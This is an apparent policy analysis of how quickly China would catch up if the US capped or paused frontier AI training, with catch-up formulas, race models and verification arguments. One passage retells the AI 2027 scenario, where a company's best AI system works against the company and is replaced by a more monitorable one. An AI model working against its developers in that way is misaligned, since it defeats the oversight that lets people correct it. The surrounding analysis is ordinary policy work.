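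This test matters for a cap because it covers the case where training compute stops growing. Below the threshold, AI researchers would help, but progress would gradually slow unless companies added people or chips. Above it, American progress could accelerate even if every training run stayed within the cap.

Existing models could legally do much of this work, such as writing code, running experiments below the cap, and looking for better training data. Patel and Han cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who noted that automated researchers could test many data improvements just by training on different datasets. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

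It is unclear how well more researchers, human or AI, can make up for a shortage of experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how four AI companies changed their mix of staff and compute as prices changed. Researchers can easily replace compute in one version of the analysis, but they cannot replace it at all in the version that assumes useful experiments must be close to the size of the frontier model. The data are too limited to show which version is right.

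Even the second version leaves more room for progress under a cap than it seems to. Large experiments become scarce mainly because frontier models keep growing. If the largest legal training run stayed at 10^25 FLOP, companies could afford more full-size experiments every year.

A cap would still slow automated research because the AI systems doing the research would improve less. Companies could not train larger successors, and a ban on fine-tuning would also prevent them from making their best existing models better at research.

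Running more copies of the same model helps only up to a point. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly leveled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars per run. Human researchers kept finding improvements at higher spending.

### The rebound after a pause

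During a temporary pause, companies could continue to buy chips and test new methods in small runs, then use both in a large run when the pause ended. If computing power grows 3.3-fold a year and efficiency threefold, a developer could follow a one-year pause with a training run that has about ten times the effective compute of its last large run. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, this would add 15 ECI points, about as much as the frontier would have gained in that year without a pause. After a two-year pause, the gain would be 30 points.

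In this example, the pause delays more powerful models but has almost no effect on how capable they are a few months after it ends. The jump when the pause ends would be much smaller if the law also stopped companies from adding chips. With no new chips and efficiency only doubling each year, the jump after two years would be 9 points.

There are good reasons to expect a strong rebound. Chips keep most of their value through a short pause, and companies would compete to release the first new model. Some methods that looked unimpressive in small runs might work very well in large ones, as the transformer did. Researchers would also have had time to prepare the next run in detail. Amodei expects a partial rebound of this kind after Anthropic's postponed training run.

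But methods that work in small runs can fail in large ones. In 2020, OpenAI researchers used fairly small models to estimate how developers should divide compute between a larger model and more text. They recommended too little text, and developers learned this only when Google DeepMind published better measurements in 2022. After a long pause, companies would have many untested assumptions of this kind, and some of their first large runs would probably disappoint. Patel and Han add that large runs often fail for reasons that small ones don't, such as unstable training or chips running out of memory. Teams that hadn't done a large run for years would be out of practice.

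Companies might also have fewer spare chips than the example assumes. AI developers fund much of their spending with outside investment, and investors might not finance data centers for models that nobody could legally train. Companies could also rent out or sell chips they already had. The superintelligence bill's approval rules would also spread out new training runs.

After a pause of a few months, US progress would probably rebound almost completely, because companies would keep their staff and their chip orders. After a pause of several years, the rebound would recover a smaller share of the lost progress, but it could be larger in absolute terms.

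Such a jump could undo some of the safety benefit of a pause, because governments and companies would have little time to test the new models and prepare safeguards. Congress could reduce this risk by raising the cap in steps. If the cap tripled every year, for example, larger runs would add only about 7 ECI points a year, plus any gains from applying the accumulated methods at the new scale.

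## How fast the lead would shrink

A cap of 10^25 FLOP might slow American progress to between a third and half of its present speed, and a stricter law could almost stop it. How long the US then stayed ahead would depend on the size of its lead, how fast each country progressed, and how much Chinese developers rely on new American models. The calculations below are illustrations that use round numbers, not published forecasts, and their results depend heavily on the assumptions.

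### If American progress stopped completely

Let B be the backward-looking gap in years, g_U and g_C the yearly progress of the US and China in ECI points, and D the difference between their best models in points. The US gained the difference over the period B, so

D = B × g_U

Suppose the US leads by seven months, the average that Epoch AI measured between 2023 and 2025, and both countries gain 14 points a year. The difference is then 7/12 × 14, or about 8.2 points. If the US stops, China has to cover those points at its own speed:

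time to parity = D / g_C

Here, China's best model reaches parity with the best American one after 8.2 / 14 = 0.58 years, or about seven months.

The lead would shrink more slowly if Chinese companies progress more slowly than American ones. On scaling01's trend lines from July 2026, Anthropic gained 18.1 points a year even without Mythos Preview, while Z.ai gained 16.2 and Moonshot 13.8. At Anthropic's rate, a seven-month lead equals 10.6 points. Z.ai would need about eight months to gain that many points, and Moonshot about nine.

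The lead is usually measured by how long ago the US reached China's current level, and this measure would not show the lead shrinking during a pause. Suppose the US stops on January 1, when China is at the level the US reached the previous June 1. By April 1, China has reached the US level of September 1, which is again seven months earlier. The measured lead stays at seven months until China catches up on August 1, even though by April the US is only four months of progress ahead. During a pause, officials would have to track the difference in capability instead.

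### If American progress only slowed down

If the US continues at a fraction s of its earlier speed, China closes the gap only by the difference between the two speeds:

time to parity = D / (g_C − s × g_U)

If the US slows to half speed, it gains 7 points a year while China gains 14, so China closes the 8.2-point gap in 8.2 / (14 − 7) = 1.17 years, or 14 months. The lead lasts 10.5 months if the US slows to a third of its speed and 21 months if it slows to two-thirds. China never catches up if the US still gains at least as many points a year as China after slowing. For example, if China gained only 10 points a year, the US could slow to three-quarters of its speed and still gain 10.5.

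Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, better methods might still add 4.5 to 7 points a year. If the best existing models, which companies could keep fine-tuning, also improved at that rate, the lead would last 10 to 14 months. If the law banned fine-tuning models above the cap, those models would barely improve, and China would catch up in just over seven months.

Narrower restrictions would shrink the lead less. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published on the blog Noahpinion, argues that any intervention should target only development work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. The US might keep most of its speed under such a rule, although the restricted work could also be the work that drives progress.

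### If China depends on American models

So far, China's speed has been constant. But Chinese developers learn from American models, and they would have less to learn as they approached the level at which the US had stopped. A simple way to include this is to split China's progress into an independent part, a, and a part proportional to the remaining difference:

China's speed = a + k × remaining difference

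The constant k is the amount that each unit of the American lead adds to China's rate of progress. If the lag was steady before the stop, China was progressing as fast as the US when the difference was D. So a + k × D = g_U, which gives k = (g_U − a) / D.

After the stop, the remaining difference x shrinks at China's speed, and that speed falls as x falls:

dx/dt = −(a + k × x)

The solution is x = (D + a/k) × e^(−kt) − a/k, where t is the time since the stop. It reaches zero when e^(kt) = g_U / a. Substituting for k gives

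time to parity = B × g_U / (g_U − a) × ln(g_U / a)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose half of China's progress is independent, so a is 7 points a year. China starts at 14 points a year and slows to 7 by the time it draws level, which takes 7 × 2 × 0.693 = 9.7 months. If only a quarter is independent, it takes 12.9 months.

Based on the efficiency estimates, between a quarter and half of China's progress seems to depend on the American frontier, which gives 8.1 to 9.7 months. The 12.9-month figure requires a dependence of three-quarters, well above that range.

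The formula assumes that the benefit of following fades gradually, but it might not. If existing American models were enough for Chinese developers to keep their current speed, they would reach parity after seven months. If half of their progress depended on a constant supply of new American models, their speed would halve at once and parity would take 14 months.

Dependence matters much more when the US slows down than when it stops. Combining the two effects gives

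time to parity = B × g_U / (g_U − a) × ln((g_U − s × g_U) / (a − s × g_U))

as long as China's independent speed is higher than the reduced American speed. For a seven-month lead, the results are:

| US speed after the restriction | China fully independent | Three-quarters independent | Half independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 7 months | 8 months | 10 months |
| One-third | 10.5 months | 13 months | 19 months |
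| Half | 14 months | 19 months | Never |
| Two-thirds | 21 months | 39 months | Never |

The lead can shrink from seven months even where the result is "never." If the US continues at two-thirds of its speed and half of China's progress is independent, the difference falls from 8.2 points to about 2.7 and stays there. At half speed, it approaches zero without reaching it.

The right-hand column is the best case for a unilateral slowdown, and it is consistent with ChinaTalk's view that limits on American developers would shrink the lead without eliminating it. *America First*, a Substack essay, speculates that coordination between American companies might slow the frontier while preserving their lead. It calls for a statistic that nobody publishes, the share of each foreign release that derives from the public capabilities of American models. If that share were high, American action alone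 might work almost as well as a global agreement, and much faster. The table supports that reasoning for a slowdown, but a complete stop would still end the lead within about a year.

### What is left after a pause

The next table shows how much of the lead would remain at the end of a pause for five starting leads. The remaining lead is in months of American progress at normal speed. The lower figure in each range assumes that none of China's progress depends on the US, and the higher figure assumes that half of it does.

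| Starting lead | Time to parity | Left after 3 months | Left after 6 months | Left after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 to 5.5 | 1 to 1.5 | None, China ahead | None, China ahead |
| 7 months | 7 to 10 | About 4 | 1 to 2 | None, China ahead |
| 9 months | 9 to 12.5 | About 6 | 3 to 4 | Almost none, or China ahead |
| 12 months | 12 to 17 | About 9 | 6 to 7 | 0 to 2.5 |
| 24 months | 24 to 33 | About 21 | About 18 | 12 to 13 |

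A three-month pause would leave the US ahead even if it began with a lead of only four months. A six-month pause would erase most of today's lead, and a year-long pause would probably erase all of it. The US could regain some of it if progress rebounded strongly.

Most advocates of slowing down want more time than this. Amodei's "extra year or two" is one of the shorter requests. To stop for a year without losing first place, the US would need a lead of 12 months, or just under nine months if half of China's progress depends on the US. To stop for two years, it would need a lead of 24 months, or about 17 on the same assumption.

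Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, introduce *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for a cautious decade before superintelligence arrives in 2040. No unilateral lead could last that long, but the plan does not rely on one because it begins with a verified deal between the US and China.

*The scramble*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a plan that needs much less time. In its scenario, a president suddenly becomes alarmed about superintelligence, and two to four weeks of emergency decisions lead to an interim deal with China. That deal allows about three months to prepare a lasting one. The US would begin alone but bring China in early. A four-month stop would leave about three months of a seven-month lead, so the current lead seems long enough for this plan if the talks move quickly.

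The US lead would not last long enough to put an ordinary treaty in place. According to the essay, the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and another two to implement. If the US stopped completely, even a 24-month lead would be gone before a treaty on that schedule took effect.

The timing of a slowdown also matters. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a slowdown that comes too early or is badly run can leave the world worse off than before, because it could use up lead time and political support without making AI much safer. For example, a six-month pause would use up six months of the lead even if nobody improved the safeguards during it.

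### Whether the lead could grow to 12 to 24 months

Anthropic argued in its May 2026 essay *2028* that the US and its allies may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead in frontier capabilities." That would require ending both distillation and China's illicit or indirect access to American chips. Anthropic also called for tighter limits on the parts and servicing that China's chipmakers need, and for a law that makes distillation clearly illegal.

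In the essay's favorable scenario, China does not match the major American releases of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the unfavorable one, the loopholes stay open and China is only a few months behind. Anthropic also expects a lead in computing power to compound, because it allows more experiments and stronger models will help build the next ones.

The essay also cites an estimate that the US would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions, which allows a rough check of the 12 to 24 months. Putting 11 instead of 7 into the earlier formula for China's lag gives 10 months if efficiency improves sixfold a year and just under 13 if it improves threefold. With an 11-fold advantage, the lag reaches 24 months only if China gains nothing from better methods. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a 24-month lag would require the US to have almost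 100 times as much computing power.

Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in 2028 will be about that large, but the forecast counts only new chips and, for Huawei, only those with Chinese memory. China would also have the chips it already owns and those made by other Chinese companies. A lead of about a year is therefore plausible if both policies work well, but a two-year lead would probably require the self-reinforcing effect that Anthropic describes.

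Critics doubt that limiting China's computing power can preserve even the present US lead. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an article in the newsletter ChinAI, accuses Anthropic of holding unquestioned beliefs and ignoring contradictory evidence. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two to three months, down from 12–14 months, and takes this as evidence against relying on such limits. If that estimate is right, a complete stop to large US training runs would end the lead in two to four months. However, most independent tests show a longer lag, and the gap has widened again more than once since 2024.

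Stopping China from distilling American models could lengthen the US lead, but it would also make that lead shrink faster during a pause. China would depend less on the US, so it would lose less when the US paused. The lower figures in the table would then be the better guide, and a 12-month lead would last about 12 months rather than 17.

Building the lead would also take time. If the US waited until early 2028 to restrict training, its models would gain about another 15 points at the current rate. The US would then begin the pause with a larger lead, but more dangerous models would already be in use.

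### Unreleased American models

Public scores may understate the US lead. In July 2026, scaling01 suspected that American companies were holding back their strongest models, partly because the legal status of models with dangerous abilities was unclear, and presumed that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 had already finished training. Both came out about seven weeks later, in early September.

If an American company has an unreleased model three months ahead of the public frontier when the restriction begins, the true US lead is ten months instead of seven. A fully independent China would need ten months to match that model.

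If half of China's progress depends on American models, secrecy makes a larger difference. China would reach the public frontier after 9.7 months and would then have no better American model to learn from. The remaining 3.5 points would take another six months at its independent speed, for a total of almost 16 months. If the company released the model on the day the US stopped, Chinese developers could learn from it, and the total would fall to about 12 months.

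A restriction that stopped large training runs but let developers sell finished models would therefore reduce the US lead. The calculation leaves out theft, which could transfer the hidden model in a day, and hidden Chinese models, which could become more common. Anthropic's essay reports that Chinese developers seem to be moving away from open releases and keeping their best models to themselves.

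### How much seven months is worth

A lead of seven months means more when AI is improving quickly. One way to see this is through the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. scaling01 puts the doubling time for software tasks at about four months. A seven-month lead then corresponds to a factor of

2^(7/4) ≈ 3.4

Suppose the US lead is seven months and the length of tasks that models can do doubles every four months. If the best American model could do tasks that take a programmer 20 hours, the best Chinese model could do tasks that take about six. If task length doubled every seven months instead, the American model could do tasks only twice as long as the Chinese model could. At the four-month rate, a lead of four months is a factor of 2, a year is a factor of 8, and two years is a factor of 64.

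These factors help explain why people who expect rapid progress are so reluctant to give up even a few months. In seven months of an American stop, China's models would go from doing six-hour tasks to doing 20-hour tasks if they followed the same trend.

The difference would be even larger if AI systems took over AI research. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in 2025, AI makes methods improve ten times as fast by June 2027. Overall progress is only about five times as fast, because computing power keeps growing at its normal rate. At that speed, a two-month lead is worth about ten months of ordinary progress.

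### Steady progress and a constant Chinese pace

The formulas assume that China's speed changes only through its dependence on the US. This is reasonable over a few months, since Chinese developers already have most of the chips they will use in that time. Moderate changes in speed also have a fairly small effect. China would close a seven-month gap in about six months if its speed rose steadily and doubled within a year, and in nine months if its speed fell by half over a year.

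The assumption is much weaker over several years. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that China will make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s, or the late 2030s if the US enforces strict sanctions. The project thinks the decisive period for AI will come in 2027 and 2028, while China is still short of chips, but it agrees that China will be in a strong position if that period comes in the 2030s. A long US pause could push the decisive period toward the 2030s, when China would have more chips. China's government could also respond to a pause by giving its best developers more money and chips.

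Progress is also less smooth than in the formulas. China would have further to go than the average lag implies if the US stopped just after releasing an unusually strong model, and less far if it stopped just before. China would also catch up by releasing a particular model, which could come a few months before or after the calculated date.

The formulas also treat each country as a single competitor. A restriction would not slow every American developer equally. If the fastest Chinese developer kept its pace, China would catch up sooner than national averages imply.

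### Published scenarios of an American slowdown

Few people have published estimates for a slowdown in the US alone. The closest is a footnote in *The scramble*, which puts China six months behind the American frontier and 8 to 10 months away from matching Mythos-class models, because its computing power is growing later. The author guesses that if the US slowed down, China would need 10 to 14 months to reach the level where the US stopped, since it could no longer distill new models or watch American progress.

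The slowdown therefore lengthens China's path by 25% to 40%. The formula with dependence gives the same increase if between half and five-eighths of China's progress is independent, a share within the range suggested by the efficiency estimates. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the author presents the figure as a guess and does not explain its basis.

*AI 2027* is more pessimistic. In its story, the fictional American company OpenBrain leads its Chinese rival, DeepCent, by two months when evidence appears that OpenBrain's best AI system is working against the company. Opponents of a pause warn that stopping alone "could hand the AI lead to China." In the version where OpenBrain slows down, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to do so in October 2027. By December, the two companies' systems are about equally capable.

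The simple formula would have predicted a longer delay. In August, DeepCent progresses at half of OpenBrain's speed, mainly because it has fewer chips. At that rate, DeepCent should need four months to close a two-month gap. OpenBrain loses its lead faster because, besides pausing, it shuts down its best system and spends October training a replacement that is easier to monitor but less capable. The replacement speeds up AI research 20-fold, down from 70-fold with the old system.

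The formulas assume that the US at least keeps the models it has. If a law made companies withdraw their strongest models, the difference D would shrink on the first day. For a seven-month lead, withdrawing a model three months ahead of the next best would leave only four months to parity.

OpenBrain recovers because the US president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AI projects of five American competitors and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. The act lets the government direct private industry in the interest of national defense. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. By February 2028, OpenBrain's new system speeds up research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for DeepCent's. American cyberattacks also slow the Chinese project.

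The recovery of the lead in this ending is weaker evidence than its loss. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the ending to show how humans might stay in control, starting from the same crisis as their darker ending, and they say it is not a recommendation. OpenBrain also never stops training altogether, and it resumes development within weeks on far more chips than before. A US law capping every large training run would prevent that.

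## How China and other governments might respond

The estimates of when China would catch up assume that its developers carry on as before, except that they learn less from new American models. But China could respond to a US restriction by speeding up to take the lead, or by slowing down too. If the US stopped completely with a seven-month lead, China could catch up in about six months if it doubled its speed within a year, or in 14 months if it halved its speed at once.

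### What China's government and companies want

Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers mainly want people and companies to use AI widely, and that they are not trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He also said on the Brookings podcast that wide use is their main goal. National programs such as the AI Plus Initiative serve that goal.

Anthropic disagrees. Its *2028* essay describes the Chinese Communist Party as highly motivated to make China the leading AI power, and cites the tens of billions of dollars Beijing has put into AI and chips. It also reports that Chinese military strategists see AI as a way to catch up with the US armed forces and eventually surpass them. This view of China's aims supports the stricter export controls that Anthropic wants.

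Both accounts could be right. A government that mainly wants AI in its factories and armed forces still benefits from having the best models. Chan also attributes China's priorities partly to its shortage of chips and capital, so those priorities could change if an American pause gave China a chance to take the lead.

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than the state. Chan notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about trying to achieve AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap toward superintelligence. Moonshot's decision to train a model as large as K3 suggests that it also wants to compete at the frontier. These companies would probably continue if the US paused, unless their government stopped them.

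### Speeding up, carrying on or slowing down

The main reason to expect China to speed up during an American pause is that the pause would give it its first chance to lead. China's latest five-year plan already calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome US-led export controls, according to Chan. But Chinese developers are short of chips, and extra money would not produce many more chips within a few months. The government could act faster by moving chips from many companies to one or two developers, though this would disrupt the other companies' work.

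In the first months, China would most likely carry on as before, because that requires no decision from Beijing. Chinese developers compete with one another for customers, and none of them could safely assume that the others would slow down.

There is some evidence that China might slow down too. When he met Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Xi Jinping called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Anthropic reports growing concern about safety among Chinese researchers, and Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's cyber abilities. However, Anthropic cites a finding that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025.

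Chinese officials reacted coldly when Amodei and other American executives called for slower AI development in September. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called for open and inclusive development but did not say whether China would slow down.

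The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) describes two other responses. Chen Yixin, a top security official, warned that AI in hostile hands could threaten China's political security and critical infrastructure, and accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold others back. The state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" because it called for both a slower pace and restrictions on chip sales to China.

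These statements show that Beijing takes some dangers of AI seriously and distrusts American proposals to slow down. They are weak evidence about how it would respond to an actual pause, because Amodei was asking to keep the American lead, which a pause would put at risk.

### A model of racing and caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to study how competition affects caution. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

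The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all teams know one another's capabilities, and the best team leads the second by Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to reduce its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. Its AI would then succeed with roughly that probability. If it let the leader win, its expected payoff would be s × (1 − e). Overtaking does not pay as long as

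s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e), or s ≤ Δ / e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. Either doubling the lead or halving the enmity reduces the risk to 40%.

This supports Amodei's view that the US can be only as cautious as its lead allows. It also implies that better relations with China could make the US safer even if its lead did not grow.

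Knowledge of rivals' progress usually makes the race more dangerous in this model. For an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Number of teams | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Teams that know they are closely matched have a strong reason to cut precautions. The race is always safest when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own. But when enmity between teams is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for each team to know everyone's capabilities than to know only its own.

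The model leaves out much that matters for a US restriction. In it, teams choose their safety level once and cannot pause, and a follower cannot learn from the leader or catch up over time. Only the winner's AI can cause harm, so the model does not cover a second country that builds a dangerous system later. It also assumes that all teams feel the same enmity toward each other. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements could help teams avoid the race, but the model does not include them or inspections.

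*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing toward superintelligence and pausing. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that wins by racing has a 15% risk of losing control of the AI. Each state's choice depends on how bad it thinks losing control would be, relative to the benefit of winning safely.

The next table uses their formulas to show how high that cost must be before a state prefers to pause. It assumes that the winner takes everything and that the more capable state usually wins (an uncertainty setting of 0.1). The last two columns are for a leader with a 90% chance of winning when both states make the same choice.

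| A state pauses if | Equal rivals | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other state pauses | Cost above 1.6 | At any cost | Cost above 3.7 |
| The other state races | Cost above 8.9 | Cost above 1.0 | Cost above 17 |

If both states put the cost at 2, the leader pauses and the follower races. If both put it at 5, the leader would pause even if the follower raced, and the follower then prefers to pause too. Equal rivals that put the cost at 5 could both race or both pause, depending on what each expects the other to do.

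China's response would therefore depend on how much its leaders fear losing control of AI, which outsiders cannot measure. The study's exact thresholds mean little because they depend on assumed numbers. The study also treats the whole competition as a single decision and has not been peer-reviewed. Two of its seven authors are also at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

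### Whether pausing first would make an agreement more likely

Barnett and Scher argue for halting first because doing so would show other governments that the fear of AI is sincere. Any government can say that it fears AI, but one that intended to race would not want to give up part of its lead.

The signal would help most if both countries preferred a joint pause to a race but each feared the other would cheat. It would achieve little if China preferred to race even against a paused rival, as the follower does in the example with a cost of 2.

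China could also doubt that the pause was real or would last, because American companies could keep improving unreleased models and a new Congress could end it. Beijing might see the pause as another attempt at containment if it came with new export controls, as both of Sanders's bills envisage. The Global Times editorial suggests this risk is real.

Critics say that if the US paused first, it would give away bargaining power, because China would get more time to catch up without promising anything in return. Chinese negotiators could drag out the talks, since every month would improve their position. Anthropic argues that engagement with China on safety works best when the US has a large lead.

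China could also have a reason to delay an agreement. A joint pause would preserve the gap between the two countries, so China would be agreeing to stay behind. If the US had already stopped large training runs, China could catch up first and then agree to a pause as an equal.

The US could reduce this problem by making its pause short and conditional. For example, it could stop for three months and extend the pause only if China stopped too. With a seven-month lead, it would still be about four months ahead if the talks failed. China would have to believe that the US would resume, so American companies would need to keep their chips and staff ready. A conditional pause seems better than an open-ended one because it gives China some evidence of American intentions and a reason to respond quickly.

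### What a joint pause would need

If other governments agreed to pause too, the US would not lose its lead during the pause, so the pause could last longer than the time it would otherwise take them to catch up. The main danger would be that one country kept developing AI in secret.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to study how long such an agreement could hold. In the model, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up with a stopped leader, and development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. These assumptions come from the AI Futures Project. The results are therefore illustrative and depend on pessimistic inputs.

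In Gan's model, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if only the leader pauses for a year, and 27% if both pause for a year. A one-year joint pause is therefore barely safer than a one-year pause by the US alone, but a joint pause can last longer. A two-year joint pause lowers the chance to 7%, whereas a leader that paused alone for more than 12 months would lose its lead.

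These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once the first country safely gets through the most dangerous period of development. If the other country must go through it too, the chance of catastrophe after a two-year joint pause is 79%. A pause therefore gives little lasting protection unless the second country also develops AI safely.

Gan describes the verification arrangements in the AI Futures Project's Plan A. Under the plan, each country declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centers. Training takes place only in audited clusters, and researchers make their work transparent. Some of these measures could expose military or commercial secrets, a common obstacle to arms control.

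Inspectors would not have to catch every violation. In Gan's example, compliance is worth 2.5 to a country, a successful secret advance 3.2, and an open race 1.0. If inspectors expose the secret advance in time, the other country resumes development and both end up in the race. With a probability p of timely detection, cheating does not pay if

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

so p must be at least 32%. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two-thirds of the time, which many governments would find unacceptable.

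Detection also has to become faster as the pause goes on. Both countries keep adding chips, so a follower that started cheating later would need less time to catch up:

| Months into the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months |

An inspection system that takes ten months to find a secret project would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later. With Gan's assumed inspection costs, the agreement stops being worthwhile once the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months, which happens after about 19 months. Halving those costs extends the 19 months to almost 32, and doubling them makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Limits on new chips would presumably also help, since growth in computing power shortens the time the follower needs to catch up.

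The starting figure of 12 months is probably too high. It requires about 80% of the follower's progress to come from the leader, while the efficiency estimates put that share between a quarter and a half for China. With that share, under the earlier formula for China's dependence, a six-month lag would give a starting figure of only about seven or eight months, which is already close to Gan's limit.

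Without reliable inspections, even developers that want to stop may keep going. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models AI companies and finds that when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, they prefer to stop only if their rivals stop. If they cannot observe one another well, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the others will quit first.

Inspections would also show each country how far along the other is. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, that knowledge usually increases the danger, but the model doesn't include an agreement to enforce. Inspectors could limit the problem by reporting whether training runs comply and keeping research results confidential.

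### The US-China talks since September 2026

In September, the US and China agreed to an incident channel and an AI dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits," according to both governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also promised another exchange, by November according to the American text and in November according to the Chinese one. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

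Before the Shenzhen meeting on November 19, Treasury Secretary Bessent gave the dialogue more specific aims. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he wanted the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models, prevent misunderstandings, keep human judgment in control and alert each other to serious incidents.

The clearest result so far is an agreement between Trump and Xi, as described by Bessent, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account of the meeting also included a promise of closer cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. None of these accounts mentions a formal session of the dialogue,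 although officials may have met without publicity.

The reported results do not include a limit on training runs, and the Trump administration does not appear to want one. In September, Trump called efforts to slow AI development a "SICK conspiracy," and he later opposed global AI rules in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said after the meeting that the best defense against dangerous Chinese models was for American developers to keep their lead.

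The dispute over chips could also damage the talks. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the US restricted overseas chip rentals three days before the meeting. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce lasts until January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

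Limited cooperation on safety seems more plausible than a joint pause. Chan suggests that the two countries develop common safety protocols and share information about suspicious uses of their models. These measures would not require either country to reveal how it trains its models, but they would not slow AI development either. They could build some of the trust and working contacts that a larger agreement would need.

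### Allies and other countries

Allies of the US could copy the restriction or invite the developers it displaced. The EU would find it easiest to copy, because its AI Act already places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the same threshold as in the superintelligence bill. But European governments that worry about depending on American technology might prefer to use a US pause to catch up.

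The Gulf states have the strongest reasons to invite developers, since they have capital and cheap energy but lack expertise. The UK and Canada could offer experienced researchers and familiar legal systems. If several of these countries accepted American teams, the restriction could increase the number of competitors in the race it was meant to slow. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, danger usually increases with the number of teams. Roussel and colleagues expect that more competing states would make a pause less attractive to each of them.

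The US government would have considerable influence over these choices because all of these countries depend on American-designed chips. The export ban in S. 4214, the data center bill, would give allies a strong incentive to copy the restriction, but few could quickly pass laws broad enough to exempt them from the ban. The superintelligence bill would put less pressure on them unless the US government followed it with new export controls.

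The US would have less influence over countries that rely on Chinese models. Xi has called for a framework for AI governance among Global South countries and presents China as a pioneer of open-source AI. These countries could keep using Chinese open-weight models whatever the US did, and few of them have companies that a cap on very large training runs would affect.

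## Earlier technological leads and domestic restrictions

Estimating when China would catch up with a paused US requires judging both China's progress from outside and how much the US would lose by restricting itself. American history provides a test case for each. US intelligence tried to forecast the first Soviet atomic bomb, and in 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for stem cell research, a field the US had helped pioneer.

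### The forecast of the first Soviet atomic bomb

The US tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945. Its intelligence analysts then had to estimate how long the Soviet Union would need to build one, which is a forward-looking gap. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces how their forecasts changed:

| Date of forecast | When the first Soviet bomb would be ready |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
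| December 1947 | Probably not before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| August 24, 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

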